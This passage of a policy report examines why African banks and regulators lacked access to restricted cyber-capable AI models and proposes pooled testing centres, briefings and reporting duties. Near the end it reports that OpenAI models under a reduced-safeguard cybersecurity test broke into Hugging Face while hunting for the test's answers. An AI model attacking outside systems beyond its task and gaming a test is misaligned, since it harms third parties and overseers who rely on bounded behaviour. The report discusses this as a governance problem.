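| South Africa's Prudential Authority | Some: it asked the FSB for guidance on frontier systems | None known | Weak: no sign that it has tested a model | Strong over its own institutions, none over developers |
| Central banks of Nigeria, Kenya and Mozambique | Weak | None known | Weak: questionnaires and loss figures, but no tests | Some: general cybersecurity duties in Nigeria and Kenya |
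| FSB, Basel Committee and IMF | Some: South Africa as a member, others through regional groups | None known | Weak | Some: South Africa helps draft guidance, others comment |
| Safety summits and institutes | Some: several governments signed declarations | None known | Some: Kenya's fraud tasks and Kiswahili grading | Weak: the network writes only voluntary guidance |
| UN dialogue | Some: every government may speak, but few raised frontier models | None: the UN has no models to offer | Strong: eight of the panel's 40 members | None: the dialogue cannot bind anybody |

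No African institution is known to have had access to a restricted model in any of the six cases. In the international cases, African participation was broadest at the UN, which has no power over developers.

National wealth alone does not explain these scores. Banks in Germany and the Netherlands also lacked Mythos in April, and Kenya joined the network of safety institutes while South Africa, a richer country, did not. Wealth may still matter indirectly, by making it easier to build models, hire testers or qualify to join a financial body.

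### Where developers and computers are

A company that builds frontier models needs specialised chips, a large and steady supply of electricity, and investors who can wait for a return. Its home government has legal power over it that other governments lack.

Very few countries have such companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. The Next Web (2026) gives lower counts of 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Most wealthy countries therefore build few notable models or none.

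Three estimates of computing power, each made in a different way, show the United States in the lead. The UN panel puts 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace chips and estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) measured the electrical capacity of AI-oriented data centres and found 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, including 9.2 gigawatts (67 per cent) in the United States.

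Africa has roughly 15,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). That is fewer than are planned for a single campus in the United Arab Emirates. The continent has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 2 per cent of global data-centre capacity according to the same paper, and less than 1 per cent according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). Both capacity estimates include data centres that do no AI work.

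Data centres and electricity are also spread very unevenly across the continent. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt, and describes daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa. In Nigeria, only a quarter of the installed generating capacity is available. Ethiopia's power stations have a combined capacity of about 9.5 gigawatts, barely more than that of the AI-oriented data centres Xie and colleagues found in the United States.

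The gap in investment is even wider. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and The Next Web gives $12.4 billion for China. The OECD's *Harnessing AI in Finance for Financial Inclusion in Africa* found only one notable African AI deal, worth less than $100 million. The chapter's summary applies this finding to all of 2024, but its main text refers only to the last quarter. The last quarter seems more likely, because the chapter also reports more than $190 million in venture capital for AI in South Africa between 2019 and 2024. Private investors put about that much into AI in the United States every six hours in 2025. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training one leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, about five times South Africa's total for those six years.

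These figures are a good explanation for why no African company builds frontier models, but a weaker one for why no African institution is known to have tested one, because testing costs far less than training. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The British and Singaporean institutes have both tested models built abroad.

Location mattered more through the law. In June the US government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and since October it has helped review applications for the most sensitive tests. Neither Kenya nor Germany could have done the same, because Anthropic is not based in either country.

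### Companies' choice of users

No law required Anthropic to give anyone access to Mythos. The company looked for organisations whose software many people depend on, and African banks had no way to challenge that choice. This is normal for the industry, since private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. The UN panel concludes that many decisions about access and release "sit inside private firms", and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

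Most of the world's AI computing power also belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Three of the five were founding partners in Project Glasswing, as one would expect if Anthropic chose companies for the reach of their software.

European banks' experience is the best evidence for this explanation. They had money, security staff and influential regulators, but in April they still had to wait. The main division then was between a group of mostly American companies and everybody else.

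By June, however, the division looked more like one between rich and poor countries. Press reports named organisations from 14 countries in the second round, all wealthy except India. European bodies had waited eight weeks. African banks waited 26 weeks for an application process with published conditions, and none is publicly known to have obtained a Mythos model through it.

This pattern does not prove that Anthropic favoured wealthy countries, because the number of African applicants is unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 European and 5 African organisations applied, and that each had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance regardless of location. Anthropic would admit about 50 of the European organisations, and the chance that it would admit no African ones would be 59 per cent (0.9⁵). With 50 African applicants, that chance would fall to about 0.5 per cent. Capitec's appears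 to be the only African application in the spring on public record, so the true number may have been small.

A developer might also hesitate to give a hacking tool to some public bodies. Tombe and Kilungu write that Kenya's government ordered an internet shutdown during the 2024 protests and that critics accuse it of making online dissidents disappear. There is no sign that such concerns influenced Anthropic, and they would hardly apply to a private bank.

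### Membership of the financial bodies

The Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee admit countries whose financial systems matter to the rest of the world. This criterion keeps out almost all of Africa and most other poor countries, and it explains well who can propose topics and draft standards. South Africa's central bank can help write a draft, while Nigeria's can only comment on it. Okolo and Raji see the same problem outside finance, where the AI principles of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI are gaining influence although most countries of the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere, had no part in them.

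Membership in bodies such as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) does not explain access well. South Africa is a member of the FSB, yet Capitec, a South African bank, had to apply to Anthropic for access like any other company. Central banks and finance ministries hold the seats, which give them no claim on a private developer.

Kenya's entry into the network of AI safety institutes shows that international bodies don't always shut out poor countries. The network has no size requirement, and Kenya had attended the summits from the start and had an energetic envoy. The network was probably easier to join because membership gives a country little power.

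### Too few testers and supervisors

A bank or regulator with access to a frontier model still needs people who can design a test and tell a serious result from a false alarm. The OECD says that AI professionals are scarce in Africa and that many move abroad for better pay. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI research "migrates abroad", although the estimate is not specific to Africa.

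Staff shortages explain much of the regulators' cases. South Africa's Prudential Authority said it lacked AI specialists, and many small Nigerian lenders reportedly had no security chief. These institutions could have done little with Mythos in April.

A shortage of skilled staff does not explain the case of the largest banks, since Standard Bank's security team is surely large enough to run a model and read its reports. Wealthy countries have shortages too. According to the UN panel, most countries, "including many advanced economies", cannot assess the most capable models. Many of those economies have still benefited from a few capable institutes, and a British bank can learn from its own government's tests without hiring anyone.

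A shortage of testers could be fixed sooner than a shortage of power stations. Kenya's small team improved noticeably between its two joint exercises, only months apart. Testing a model's skill at breaking into networks is harder than grading its answers in Kiswahili, so teams would probably be slower to improve at it.

### Who pays for safety research

Research groups need steady money to keep staff between projects. There appears to be no published total for spending on AI safety research in Africa, but foreign funders clearly matter. Canada's International Development Research Centre and British aid funded *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, according to the references in Iluobe and Selvan's essay. Such funding can help African researchers be heard, but it also gives donors influence over what those researchers study, and it can end when a foreign budget changes.

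The sums for AI in general are much larger. Stanford HAI reports that Britain committed $454.4 million to public AI contracts in 2024. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* describes a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which 49 countries endorsed in Kigali in 2025. Announcing the fund does not mean the money has been raised, and there is no sign that any of it is for testing models. An institute with the same annual budget as Singapore's, about S$10 million, would need far less than a thousandth of the fund each year.

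So money for safety is short partly because of decisions about how to spend money for AI. Donors rather than governments often make those decisions, and a few million dollars a year would still be a lot for many African ministries. But lack of funds cannot be the whole reason no group of African states has set up a testing body.

### What African governments say about AI

If African governments care little about frontier risk, they may not ask for a role in governing it. Iluobe and Selvan's study provides the most direct evidence of how much they care. It covers 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, dated 2023 to 2026, along with the national strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union's own strategy. The introduction gives the number of countries with strategies as twelve, but the method section and the table of results both list thirteen.

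The researchers read each document in full, having judged the collection too small and mixed for software to sort reliably by topic. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and the depth of their implementation plans. They also placed each government's speeches in one of three groups. "Development Champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "Governance Advocates" give more weight to ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine ambition with a fuller discussion of risk.

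| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
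| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
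| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Not covered | Low | Development Champion |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |

An "instrumental" strategy treats AI as a tool for development that needs managing. Every strategy rated high for its emphasis on development, as did every set of speeches except Morocco's, which rated medium. Every strategy except Mauritania's had "substantive" plans, so that dimension barely distinguishes the countries.

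Nine countries appear in both the speech and strategy collections. In four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), safety got less attention in the speeches than in the strategy, and only in South Africa did it get more. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". A strategy written by specialists may be weak evidence of what a head of government will spend time on.

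Iluobe and Selvan also divide safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety covers near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. "Structural" safety covers the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. Governments mostly discussed proximate harms. Exceptions include Kenya's strategy, which lists the power of technology platforms as a problem, and Nigeria's, which has a formal framework for assessing risks.

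A bank's exposure to Mythos does not fit this scheme neatly. Cyberattack counts as a proximate risk under the scheme, but here it comes from a frontier model's capabilities. A government could say nothing about structural safety and still take the threat to its banks seriously.

The ratings are somewhat uncertain. Iluobe and Selvan explain what each dimension covers but not how much attention to risk makes a "high" rating, and they report no check on whether a second reader would give the same ratings. The 35 statements, about three for each government or body, come only from occasions devoted to AI, and language barriers kept some others out. The set of thirteen countries is also incomplete. Iluobe and Selvan did not rate Algeria, Tunisia, Lesotho or Mauritius, which are all on Okolo and Raji's list of African countries with strategies or drafts in July 2025.

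Governments can also have worries that they leave out of public statements. Tombe and Kilungu write that African policymakers take autonomous weapons very seriously but mostly discuss them in private. The same may be true of attacks on banks, since finance ministers don't want to frighten depositors.

The essay does not compare African countries with wealthy ones, so it cannot show that African governments neglect safety more than others do. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. Stanford HAI describes a shift towards deregulation in American federal policy in 2025, and the United States also refused to sign the Paris summit's statement that year. It still kept its influence over frontier AI, because the developers are American.

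The ratings also do not match what happened in the six cases. Morocco has the highest scores but no seat in the network of institutes. Nigeria's strategy scores higher on safety than South Africa's, but it was South Africa's Prudential Authority that wrote to its institutions about frontier AI. National strategies are a weak guide to financial supervision. The OECD notes that neither the African Union's strategy nor Kenya's has specific provisions on AI in finance.

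### Neglect or sensible rationing

Iluobe and Selvan argue that governments should pay more attention to safety, especially structural risks. The obvious reply is that a poor country has to ration its money and specialists. Almost 600 million Africans have no electricity, and the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, says that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while that is true. On this view, it is reasonable for a minister to hire teachers before hiring people to test AI models, even if frontier risk is real.

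They give two answers. The first is that many AI harms are already happening, so safety is not a luxury that can wait. This is true of disinformation and fraud, but their own study found that governments do discuss these harms. This answer is a weak argument for spending on the structural risks that governments leave out. The second is that the choice between development and safety is partly artificial, because optimistic politicians and large technology companies influence which problems get attention. That could well be true, although the study they cite on company influence does not show how strong that influence is in any particular African ministry.

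They also warn of lock-in, meaning that early decisions about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse, so governments that wait may lose their options. The danger is smaller for access rules, which Anthropic changed in June and again in October, so a latecomer could still benefit. A technical standard that banks have built into their systems, or a long contract with one supplier, is much harder to undo.

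The cost of the measures a government skips helps distinguish neglect from rationing. A government that is rationing sensibly should skip expensive measures first and still take the cheap ones. The absence of a testing institute in Zambia or Benin fits rationing well. But asking a developer for its test results, or adding frontier AI to the agenda of a meeting already planned, costs very little. South Africa and Ethiopia did not ask for such results in Geneva, and the published topics of the FSB's Sub-Saharan meeting in July did not include AI.

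Rationing therefore seems to explain most of the missing institutions, and neglect seems to explain some of the missing requests. The evidence for neglect is thin, because officials may have made requests in private. A request also creates work that is easy to overlook, since somebody has to read the answer.

### Acting jointly across 54 states

Few African countries could afford a full testing institute alone, and a developer is more likely to deal with one strong partner than with dozens of weak ones. Joint action would help with both problems, but each government has a reason to wait for others to pay for a testing centre, since it could read the centre's published warnings without contributing.

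African governments agree on joint plans fairly often, as they did in Kigali, and the African Union's strategy favours shared regional infrastructure over separate national systems. But Okolo and Raji describe that strategy as non-binding guidance, so no member has to pay for any of it. The largest joint project in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* is commercial. Cassava Technologies, founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, is working with Nvidia on a $700 million plan for data centres in five countries.

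National laws that require some data to stay in the country add to the difficulty. Stanford HAI counts 71 such measures in sub-Saharan Africa up to 2024, more than the 66 in Europe and Central Asia. These measures give governments more control over their citizens' data, but they could also prevent a Nigerian bank from sending its records to a testing team in Nairobi. The OECD says more generally that differing rules and slow licensing deter investors.

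Europe's experience suggests that countries can build computing power by acting together. State-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely because of coordinated programmes such as the European Union's joint computing scheme. But European countries had far more money to pool than African countries have, and their cooperation did not get their banks into Project Glasswing in April. A lack of joint action therefore explains Africa's lack of computing power and testing better than it explains its lack of early access.

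Cost is not a serious obstacle to sharing a modest institute. A budget the size of Singapore's, divided equally among 54 countries, would come to about S$185,000 each. Agreeing on a host country would be harder, as would persuading central banks to show their weaknesses to staff from other governments. Yet two African currency unions already have common central banks, so such trust is possible in finance.

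### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the causes by how different 2026 would probably have been without each one, if the others had stayed the same. These rankings are estimates, and neighbouring causes could reasonably swap places.

| Cause | What its absence would probably have changed | Can African governments change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies' freedom to choose users | Large African banks might have had Mythos within weeks | Hardly, except by persuasion |
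| 2. Location of developers and computing power | An African government would have had legal power over a developer | Not soon |
| 3. Shortage of testers and supervisors | Regulators could have judged developers' claims, and small lenders could have patched faster | Yes, over several years |
| 4. Membership rules of financial bodies | More central banks could have questioned the FSB and helped to draft its guidance | Only with the consent of existing members |
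| 5. Governments' own priorities | More governments would have asked for information and access | Yes, quickly |
| 6. Difficulty of acting jointly | A shared team might have tested models that anyone can download or buy | Yes, but slowly |
| 7. Funding of safety research | Research groups would have kept more of their staff | Partly, since donors pay for much of it |

The companies' choice of partners ranks first among the causes because it directly decided who had the model, and African institutions were weaker in access than in any other form of participation. If Anthropic had been Kenyan but had chosen partners the same way, it might still have begun with the makers of widely used software. The developers' location ranks a close second because it gave one government the power to overrule the company, and because much of the money and talent follows the developers. Over ten years rather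 than one, location could well matter more.

Governments' priorities rank fifth because a change in them would have achieved little by itself in April, when no minister's statement obliged Anthropic to do anything. Priorities would matter more over a longer period because they influence how many testers a government hires and whether it contributes to a joint body. A research grant helps less if no institution will employ the people it trains.

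Wealthy countries benefit from nearly every cause in the table, although only two countries build most of the models. They can pay testers, they get seats because their financial systems are large, and their companies sell software that developers want to protect. "Wealthy countries dominate" is therefore a fair description of most of the cases, but it is misleading about the first weeks of Mythos, when American companies had most of the access and other rich countries had very little.

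African governments have most control over staff, priorities and cooperation. Improving these would mainly help them produce evidence and set agendas. It would help them get access only indirectly, by giving developers better reasons to grant it.

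## What inclusion in access and governance would require

Access to a frontier model can range from a phone call about a dangerous flaw to an account that a bank uses to test its own systems by attacking them. The simpler kinds of access would reach more African institutions, and sooner. The table lists four levels of access and gives a rough judgment of what each would require.

| Level of access | Law | Security | Staff | Money |
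|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of flaws | An agreement on who may pass a warning on, and when | A protected channel | One or two people who can reach every bank quickly | A few salaries |
| Test results shared in confidence | A confidentiality agreement, and a legal right to keep the results secret | Secure storage and a short list of readers | Specialists who can tell what a test left out | Several salaries and legal advice |
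| Supervised testing in a shared facility | Consent from the developer and the makers of the software, and possibly from the US government | Isolated computers, vetted staff, a record of every request | A permanent team of testers | About $2 million a year in the example below |
| Direct use by a bank | The developer's approval and terms of use | Strong login controls and few users | Engineers who can check and repair flaws | Tens of thousands of dollars upwards, plus repairs |

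A warning can be useful without describing the flaw. If a developer's testers break into a common payment server, supervisors can tell banks to block outside connections to it until a patch arrives. If that message leaked, attackers would learn that the server has a flaw but not how to exploit it.

Some channels for such warnings already exist. Segun and colleagues note that Africa has computer incident response teams, which coordinate defence against cyberattacks, and cite a 2022 count of 39 African countries with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. But there is no public sign that any of these teams has an agreement with a frontier developer.

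A supervisor would learn more from confidential test results than from the headline that Mythos took over a simulated company network. Full results would show how often the model succeeded, whether anybody was defending the network, and which weaknesses it used. A central bank could then ask the banks it supervises about those weaknesses first. In return, it would have to keep the results secret, which may require a change in the law where citizens can demand government documents.

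For supervised testing, the developer could keep the model on its own servers while African testers connect from a secure room. This would reduce the need for local computing power. Segun and colleagues see the shortage of that power as an obstacle to complex automated evaluations.

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since outsiders were using Mythos Preview from around the day Anthropic announced it. One facility for ten countries has fewer points of entry than ten separate ones, although its stock of undisclosed flaws would make it a more attractive target. Governments might also misuse a hacking tool. Segun and colleagues describe Ugandan activists' fears about police use of facial recognition, and the Nigerian government's request for back-end access to Twitter to delete posts. A developer would probably trust a facility run by central banks, with outside auditors, more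 readily than one run by a security ministry.

The developer is a foreign company, and its records would show it where African banks are weak. The testers could limit this risk by working on copies of widely used products instead of particular banks' systems.

Direct use suits only institutions such as Capitec or Safaricom, which have their own code to scan and engineers to repair it.

### OpenAI's tiers and the countries that qualify

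OpenAI divides direct use of its models into tiers through a programme called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, any customer can use its general-purpose models, with their normal safeguards, to review code and write patches. Under Daybreak Blue, some of these models refuse fewer security requests from approved defenders, such as requests to analyse malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, which approved organisations can use to build exploits and simulate attacks. One of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

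Blue access is little better than normal access for simulating attacks. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports an internal OpenAI test that asked models to do things such as bypass a login or combine several exploits. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with normal safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. The test largely measures how often each model refuses, so it is not a fair comparison of skill. A bank with Blue access could still sort flaws by urgency and check that patches work, which is most of what its security staff need.

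OpenAI does not publish a list of countries that qualify for Daybreak. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, which covers ordinary access to its services, lists all 54 African countries but not China or Russia. An African bank can therefore apply, but OpenAI may refuse it even if it already buys other OpenAI services.

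The public bodies OpenAI has named as users are a much narrower group. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* listed NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry, but no African body. Some African organisations may be among the unnamed users, since OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September.

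Ukraine is much poorer than the other countries on the list, so wealth is not the only criterion. It faces constant Russian cyberattacks and works closely with NATO members. It also used its diplomats, and its consul general in San Francisco announced the arrangement in September with OpenAI's head of national security policy, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Kenya's technology envoy could make a similar request, although Kenya has less strategic importance to the United States and its allies.

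OpenAI also subsidises access. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion, which will come as subsidised use of models, training, technical support and partnerships, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). American utilities, local governments and small banks come first. On 3 September, OpenAI said it intended to include "partner countries" within weeks, but did not define the term. It wanted recipients to use up the subsidised access within six months, so an African lender that applies after early March 2027 may find little left.

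OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software, but states that expressing interest does not guarantee funding or access to a model. The scheme favours small American banks, and a Kenyan savings cooperative has much in common with them.

Most small lenders could not use an account well even if they got one. OpenAI is trying a pooled approach in the United States with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides threat intelligence and help with incidents to thousands of public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities. An initial group of public bodies and water systems will receive Daybreak access, training, and hands-on help in checking flaws and arranging repairs. An African version could begin with a dozen microfinance lenders that use the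 same software.

Under OpenAI's rules, an approved organisation may test systems it does not own if it has explicit permission, but it cannot share its access with outsiders or use it to serve customers. A shared African centre would therefore probably have to join OpenAI's separate partner programme. Partners may offer managed services, in which their trained staff operate the model and customers receive only the results. The centre would first have to build and validate its service with OpenAI, including safeguards and controls.

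Any of these arrangements would make the centre dependent on a foreign company and on the government with power over that company. Segun and colleagues worry that American and Chinese companies already control much of the digital infrastructure Africa uses, and cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centres on the continent. The centre could reduce its dependence by keeping its own test software and findings, and by learning to run a model whose weights anyone can download. Such a model may be less capable, but the centre could keep using it if the US government repeated its June order.

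### Proposals for a regional body

Segun and colleagues propose the fullest plan, which has five parts: a human rights approach to AI policy, an African AI Safety Institute, public education, an early warning system with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages, and an annual forum under the African Union. The early warning system would cover deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, so bank supervisors would need a separate channel for warnings about software flaws.

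The proposed institute would test AI models built in Africa, study the risks in the region and help governments reduce them. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Testing a Kenyan chatbot and testing Mythos require different specialists, but the plan has no budget and does not rank the two tasks. If money were short, the institute would probably begin with local models, because it could test them without permission from a foreign developer.

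The forum would run for at least ten years under the African Union Commission. It would publish an annual report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of member states. Joint negotiation could improve access more than the forum's other work.

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo proposed a smaller first step in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Segun and colleagues cite the article as a call for a regional AI safety taskforce under the African AI Council. A taskforce can bring together people who have jobs elsewhere, so it could probably begin work sooner than an institute. But its members, like Kenya's outside researchers, might be busy when a developer offers a model for testing.

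Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union that would build on the Union's data policy framework and AI strategy. She thinks copying sophisticated testing institutes in 54 countries with very different resources is probably not feasible. She also wants civil society groups to be an integral part of the regional institute, because they often learn of harm before officials do. Involving them makes sense for harms such as wrongful loan refusals, but a developer will want as few people as possible to handle an unreleased hacking tool. The institute could let civil society groups help choose what it studies while a small, vetted team tests restricted models.

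The Financial Stability Board's regional groups could provide briefings without a new institution. They would need to hold confidential calls between their twice-yearly meetings, because a model can go from announcement to general sale in days. The developer would also have to agree to brief countries outside the FSB. Ethiopia and Mozambique were not on the 2023 list for the Sub-Saharan group, so they would need another way to receive briefings.

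A briefing for central bankers could easily become a token gesture if they only listen to a prepared presentation. It would be more useful if they could send questions beforehand and get written answers. For example, they might ask whether the developer has tested the model against mobile-money software and, if not, whether it will. Critics would be right to call the briefing a token gesture if such questions never changed what developers test or disclose.

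These proposals are compatible. The regional groups could start with warnings and briefings in 2027, while governments decide whether to pay for a testing institute. The groups could not run tests themselves. An institute under the African Union would have no authority over banks, so it would have to send its findings to central banks.

African governments have made few decisions so far. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy called for an annual conference on AI safety and security and an expert group on peace and security, and the Union has since appointed the experts. Segun and colleagues found little about safety in the declaration that 49 states endorsed in Kigali. There appears to be no public decision to found or fund a regional testing institute, and Orembo still described one as a possibility in July 2026.

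### The shared centre at Konza

Kenya plans to pool cyber defence nationally at Konza Technopolis, a technology city that the government is building outside Nairobi. Radio Generation's *Kenya turns to AI as cyber threats surge to 2.7 billion* describes a security operations centre that will use AI to watch the networks of government agencies and private companies day and night. It will also search for possible attacks and help subscribers respond to incidents. John Tanui, the principal secretary for ICT, said that many institutions had installed basic tools but could not monitor their networks around the clock.

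Continuous monitoring is expensive for a small institution because someone has to be on duty at all times, even if nothing happens. Covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A lender with one security officer cannot do this, but fifty lenders could share a single team, which would also notice if the same intruder tried one lender after another.

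Private companies will pay an annual fee based on the number and type of servers, firewalls and routers they want to protect. This should keep the price low for small lenders, although Radio Generation gives no amounts. The fee works less well for a lender that rents its main software, because the most important servers belong to the supplier. The Konza centre could monitor the lender's office network and still miss an attack on its accounts. A subscription bought by the supplier might protect more people than subscriptions bought by all its customers.

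The published plans for the Konza centre do not include testing frontier models. Its staff would look for intruders, while a testing team tries to find flaws before intruders do. But both kinds of work need secure premises, vetted staff and the trust of competing companies. A testing team could rent space at Konza and send its warnings through the centre.

Trust may be hard to win, because private banks would be letting a government agency watch their networks. Banks also need to know which body to call during an attack, and they could be confused. Kenya already has a national response team under the Communications Authority and a separate committee on cybercrime, and the central bank plans to add a centre for the banking sector.

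Pooled monitoring would not prevent some of the banks' losses. Kenyan banks' reported losses from cyber fraud rose by about 310 million shillings in 2025. Losses from card fraud alone rose by about 382 million, so losses from other kinds of cyber fraud must have fallen overall. A criminal who uses stolen card details in an online shop may leave no trace on the bank's network that the Konza staff could detect.

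### What legal power adds

The European Union can require AI developers to do some things that African institutions can only request. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do this. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

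These powers are more useful for obtaining warnings and test results than for gaining direct use of a model, and they do not entitle any European bank to use a restricted one. ENISA reportedly joined Glasswing in June, two months before enforcement began, so it did not need the powers to get access. The prospect of regulation may still have made Anthropic more willing to grant it.

How a public body uses its access also matters. OpenAI describes a November report in which ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with frontier models from OpenAI and other developers. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws found in the review and confirmed 95 per cent of those. Separately, Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers, and the maker issued fixes that network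 operators in Africa can also install. An African team could contribute in turn by testing software that is common there and that European agencies have less reason to examine, such as mobile-money platforms.

Without a reporting duty, even a wealthy country may hear late about an incident. Australia is rich and belongs to the international network of safety institutes, but it received late notice of an intrusion by an OpenAI agent.

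A duty to report would not always have solved the problem, because a developer can report only what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shivam explains that the models were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and attacked the company while looking for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An African central bank would therefore need information from victims and other countries' response teams, as well as warnings from developers.

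African governments could write similar duties into their own laws, but these would be harder to enforce because a developer might leave a small market rather than let officials examine its source code. Central banks have more influence through the banks they supervise. If twenty central banks required those banks' contracts with AI suppliers to guarantee notice of serious incidents within, say, 72 hours, each supplier would face one common demand instead of separate requests from hundreds of small customers. The forum that Segun and colleagues propose could agree on the wording.

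The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, provided they have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. South Africa's Prudential Authority, or a group of central banks, could ask for such an arrangement. The Commission might refuse or share very little, but the request would not require a testing institute or a new African law.

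### A new model under a pooled arrangement

A shared testing centre could help a central bank with few specialists. Suppose ten African central banks, including the Bank of Zambia, pay for a centre with twelve employees, six of whom are testers. The developer of a new model gives the testers supervised access three weeks before putting the model on general sale. The makers of 20 widely used banking and payment products have agreed to let the centre test their code.

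| Day | At the centre | At the Bank of Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | Testers start running the model on the 20 products | Staff update their list of which bank uses which product |
| −16 | The model has reported 300 flaws that it rates serious, and testers begin with the 60 in internet-facing payment software | Staff confirm emergency contacts at each bank |
| −12 | A tester confirms that outsiders could send false payments through one product, and tells its maker | Staff learn the product's name and a temporary protection, and call the five banks that use it |
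| −10 | Testers continue through the 60 flaws | All five banks have blocked connections from unknown addresses |
| 0 | The developer puts the model on general sale | Staff warn all banks to expect urgent patches |
| 10 | The product's maker issues a patch | Staff give the five banks ten days to install it |
| 20 | Testers check that the patch works | All five banks have installed it |

Suppose criminals use the new model to find the same flaw and attack on day 10. The five banks have already blocked the connections. Without the centre, the banks would learn of the flaw from the attack. If they took a week to notice the attack and two days to block the connections, criminals could send false payments for nine days. If the centre got the model only on the day of its general release, its schedule would run three weeks later, and the banks would block the connections on day 11, a day after the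 attack began.

Checking the flaws a model reports takes much longer than running the model. If each flaw takes one tester a working day to check, six testers need ten weeks for all 300, or two weeks for the 60 most urgent. At the rate reviewers found in Anthropic's May sample, about 37 of those 60 would deserve a high or critical rating. The Bank of Zambia's list of suppliers is just as important, because staff need to know which banks use a product before they can call them.

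The annual cost depends on assumptions that others can easily change:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Two new models, 20 products each, 1,000 runs per product at $20 per run | $800,000 |
| Staff | 12 people at $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Secure computers, premises, lawyers and auditors | Estimate | $360,000 |
| Total | | $2,000,000 |
| Each central bank's share | Ten equal shares | $200,000 |

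The figure of $20 per run comes from Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. At Mythos Preview's published prices, $20 pays for 400,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens. The total is roughly a quarter of what Singapore spends on its institute each year.

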